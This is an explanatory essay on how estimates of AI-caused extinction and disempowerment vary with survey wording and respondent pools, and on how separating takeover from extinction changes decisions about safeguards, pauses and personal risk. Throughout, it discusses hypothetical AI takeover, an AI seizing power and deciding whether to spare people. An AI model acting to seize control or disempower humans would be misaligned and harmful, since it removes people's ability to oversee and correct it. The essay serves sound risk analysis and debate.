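Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) and gave different groups different versions of the question.

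| Version of the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The third probability, in the last row, cannot logically be higher than the first, because any catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is also caused by AI advances. Yet its median was twice as high, and the 2022 survey produced the same pattern. Each researcher answered only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves. A likely explanation is that a catastrophe seems more probable when the question names a specific cause that people can imagine.

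The median also exaggerates the difference, because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If that share falls from just above half to just below it, the median can drop from at least 10% to 5%, although hardly anyone has changed their mind.

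Something similar probably happened in the latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the median answer to the main question rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from about 16% to 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

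AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at such venues. The answers were more than 18 months old when published and predate the incidents and warnings of 2026.

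In another question in the 2023 survey, researchers divided 100% among five outcomes of very capable AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst outcome received about 9% on average, much less than the 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* suspected that the wording of such questions affected the answers, but pointed out that the answers could be consistent if some people think severe disempowerment would be good. Checking this would require separate figures for extinction and disempowerment.

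Comparisons over time have the same problem. A commenter under *Existential risk from AI survey results* wanted to compare that survey with one from a 2008 conference, whose participants had estimated only the probability of human extinction by 2100 from superintelligent AI. To do so, the commenter had to guess how much of the total risk from AI those participants attributed to extinction.

Headlines often leave out the second half of the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how newspapers covered the 2023 results, reporting that researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. That figure covered both halves of the question, so the median researcher's probability of extinction alone could be no higher than 5%.

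*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the combined question. The models may have learned the 10% from surveys and arguments in their training data, so their agreement with the human researchers is very weak evidence that the figure is right. Their answers also don't separate extinction from disempowerment any better than the human researchers' answers do.

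Pollsters have asked the public about the two outcomes separately. In an October 2025 survey of 1,770 American adults, reported in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that humans would become unable to control AI, and 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. So at least 10% of the sample thought a loss of control was at least somewhat likely but didn't think the same of destruction.

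In a September 2026 poll by Politico and Public First, 17% of 2,064 adults thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities of disaster. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, but that figure doesn't show how large a moderate risk is, or whether everyone took "destroy" to mean "kill".

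### Polls of people who already worry about AI

Estimates can depend even more on who answers than on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50% to a version of the AI Impacts question, ten times the median for AI researchers in 2023. The wording differed slightly and two years had passed, but people who choose to attend an event about existential risk are also much more likely to be worried about it.

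A survey of people who work on these risks has the same weakness. In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, participants estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

Their comments show that they were not all answering the same question. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another did not count an outcome as disempowerment if carefully considered human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today no longer existed. A third thought full extinction was fairly hard to cause and worried mostly about consequences of new technology, such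 as nuclear war after civilisation collapsed.

The 25% describes a group that the organisers invited because of its work on existential risk, and it is not an estimate of AI takeover. One critic thought the participants represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and complained that they had read influential memos before answering. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos.

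The December 2025 questionnaire on the Effective Altruism Forum separated the outcomes, but very few people answered it. When asked for the mildest outcome they would still call doom, about 80% of 21 respondents chose something worse than disempowerment. The median probability was 15% for mass loss of life and also 15% for disempowerment without it. Someone who gave both median answers would have a P(doom) of 15% under the majority's definition and 30% under the minority's.

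Even if the 21 respondents had been a random sample, the true share who don't count disempowerment as doom could easily have been anywhere from 60% to 92%. They were volunteers on a forum where people often discuss AI risk, so the result may not even describe the forum's other readers. Only 12 people answered the question about mass death, and the last three questions had five to seven answers each, so one more person could have moved a median a long way. The poll shows that people who follow this debate closely use the word "doom" in different ways, but not how common each use is.

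### Whether to say that everyone will die

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The same month, his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quoted both correctly, but its summary gave Hubinger's window as "this decade", which could shorten it from ten years to about four.

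Other estimates had different conditions or no deadline. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave extinction at least a 10% chance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put extinction at about 50%, with no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

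These researchers meant extinction, but Christiano was talking about something else when he warned that month of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Chivers (2026) quoted him accurately, but the headline, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, made it sound as if he had predicted extinction.

Researchers argued in 2023 about whether such language misleads people. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?*, apparently Carl Shulman, pointed out that Yudkowsky had been telling podcast audiences that everyone would almost certainly be killed. The commenter thought most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He argued that if survival is fairly likely, telling people they will almost certainly die frightens them into supporting a cause they might otherwise care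 less about. He compared this to climate activists falsely claiming that missing an emissions target would soon kill everyone.

Soares cares mostly about the long-term future, and the claim that everyone will die is very useful for persuading people who don't. The commenter therefore thought Soares should check the claim as carefully as he would if it were inconvenient, but was not accusing him of lying.

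Soares replied that every plausible future he could see for humanity after such a takeover involved what he would call death. He accepted that aliens might restore people from scans, for example, but called such possibilities "exotic afterlives". He argued that most people believe in some kind of afterlife and still warn their friends about deadly dangers without mentioning it. He also doubted that people would care mainly about themselves and their families if they thought about it longer.

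The comparison with an afterlife is a good answer if the only survivors are stored copies, but not if an AI leaves people alive on Earth or in shelters, which Christiano and Greenblatt consider quite likely. Soares agreed that he should not say humanity will die if he means it will be confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely. The commenter replied that he was imagining something close to it, in which humans receive a small share of the resources. An AI could let them have good technology and room to expand without giving up much.

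Their disagreement about honesty is therefore mostly about probability. Someone who is sure that an AI would spare nobody is being honest when he says everyone will die. But Soares also said he had not thought about the question in great depth, because he was mostly focused on making the long-term future wonderful. That makes the commenter's warning about convenient claims more persuasive.

Soares told Christiano that in a half-hour talk he usually hopes to persuade people that the chance of an existential catastrophe within 20 years is more than 5%. He doesn't hide his own, far higher estimate, but he doesn't try to bring audiences up to it. Warning that AI could kill everyone is reasonable on nearly all the forecasts in this debate, since even by Greenblatt's figures the chance of extinction after a takeover by 2040 is 9–10%. To say that AI will kill everyone is correct only if both takeover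 and extinction after it are close to certain.

Greenblatt's objection was more practical. He was confused that Soares insisted on a claim that depends on details such as how aliens behave, when a takeover would be terrible whether or not everyone died. Another commenter thought the claim deserved the attention, because newcomers often get stuck on why an AI would kill anyone. Both could be right, since explaining how people might die can help a newcomer take the risk seriously, but a listener who thinks the case depends on extinction may dismiss it after hearing one good argument for survival.

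### Low doom and high existential risk

Vladimir Nesov worried about the opposite mistake, in which people hear a low probability of extinction and conclude that little is at stake. The title of his 2025 post, *Low P(x-risk) as the bailey for low P(doom)*, refers to a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone makes an ambitious claim (the bailey), retreats to a modest one (the motte) when challenged, and later returns to the ambitious claim as if they had defended it.

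The claim that AI probably won't kill everyone or do something comparably extreme is weaker than the claim that existential risk is low. Suppose an AI takes the rest of the reachable universe and leaves people only the solar system. That loss of potential is an existential catastrophe under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's strict definition, which Nesov used, though many would say humanity had escaped doom.

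Christiano's 2023 figures put the chance of disaster at 46% and the chance of mass death at 20%. Someone who quoted only the 20% as his P(doom) would leave out more than half of the chance of disaster.

Nesov's complaint depends on people caring about what humanity could have become. Someone who mainly wants their grandchildren to live long and happy lives might be content with the solar system, and could call that outcome good without hiding anything, as long as they said they were judging it by that standard.

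### Decisions the split hardly changes

Christiano said in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of billions of deaths would be unacceptably high, so the exact figure had little effect on how much he cared about AI risk. He also wants humanity to build a flourishing civilisation, which a takeover could prevent even if everyone survived. Greenblatt agreed that concern about takeover should not depend on whether it would kill everyone. He thinks an AI might well spare people, but called it "totally insane" to rely on this.

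Separating takeover from extinction doesn't change whether preventing takeover is worth working on, even for someone who cares only about deaths. If every takeover killed everyone, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point would save 1% of humanity in expectation, or about 82 million people. If takeovers killed 10% of people on average, it would save 8 million, and if they killed 90%, it would save 74 million. Even 8 million would justify an enormous effort. Anyone who also minds losing control forever has a further reason to make that effort, regardless of the death toll.

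### Decisions that depend on it

The split matters much more when choosing between different kinds of protection. The next table compares three hypothetical safeguards, starting from a 37.5% chance of takeover and using Greenblatt's estimates of what would follow.

| Measure | Chance of takeover | Expected share of humanity killed by takeover | Chance of extinction from takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
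| None | 37.5% | 19% | 8.4% |
| Prevent one takeover in ten | 34% | 17% | 7.6% |
| Halve the deaths and the chance of extinction during the seizure of power | 37.5% | 16% | 7.7% |
| Halve the chance that the AI has no motive to spare people | 37.5% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

The second measure, which might consist of vaccines, air filters and protected food stores, saves the most lives. The third might involve training models so that some concern for people survives later training, and it does the most to prevent extinction. Only the first reduces the chance that humans lose control. A single number for "extinction or disempowerment" would hide these differences, and someone relying on it might conclude that vaccines were useless because they left the chance of disempowerment unchanged.

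The effect sizes are made up, and preventing a tenth of takeovers may be much easier or harder than halving the deaths. The ranking also depends on the forecast. If AIs that took over almost never had a motive to spare people, as Soares originally argued, shelters and vaccines would save hardly anyone after a takeover, because the AI's industry would later kill the survivors. They could still save many lives if an AI tried to take over and failed.

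How long to delay powerful AI can also depend on how deadly a takeover would be. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose, very optimistically, that well-controlled AI would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived. A one-year pause would then lead to 60 million deaths that AI would have prevented. If the pause lowered the chance of takeover by one percentage point, it would save, on average, 82 million lives (1% of the world's population) multiplied by the share of people a takeover is expected to kill. For someone who only counts lives, the pause is worthwhile if that share is above 73%. It would therefore be worthwhile on Levin's figure of 89%, but not on Greenblatt's figure of about 50%.

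But if AI prevented only a tenth of deaths in its first year, a share of just over 7% would be enough. Counting years of life instead of lives also favours a pause, since most people who die in an ordinary year are old, while a takeover could kill people of any age. Anyone who highly values human control would accept the pause at a much lower death toll.

A person deciding how much risk to accept for themselves faces a similar choice. Suppose there is a 40% chance of takeover if developers go ahead, and that without a takeover, AI would halve everyone's ordinary risk of dying over the next ten years. A 40-year-old with a 3% ordinary risk of dying in that time would improve their chances of survival only if a takeover had less than about a 2% chance of killing them. Hardly anyone in this debate is that optimistic, so the 40-year-old should refuse the risk, whichever forecast they believe.

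An 80-year-old with a 50% risk of dying is in a different position. With AI, their risk is

0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5f) = 0.35 + 0.2f

where f is the chance that a takeover would kill someone who would otherwise have lived. Going ahead is better for them if f is below 75%. The 80-year-old might therefore accept AI on Greenblatt's figures but not on Levin's, even if both forecasters gave the same chance of takeover.

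Respondents to the December 2025 questionnaire also gave the lowest P(doom) at which developing AGI would be unacceptable. The median was 1%, though only a few people answered. One participant would have set the threshold as high as 80%, because they thought most of that risk was of fairly mild disempowerment, in which the AI would probably still help to end poverty and ageing. They also wanted developers to pause once they had built AGI.

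Another participant, who expected powerless people to end up dead, thought the question amounted to asking what percentage of the world's population someone was willing to kill. On that reading, even a 0.01% risk means about 800,000 expected deaths. The objection also applies to the 80-year-old, who might reasonably accept a risk of their own death but would be imposing the same risk on everyone else.
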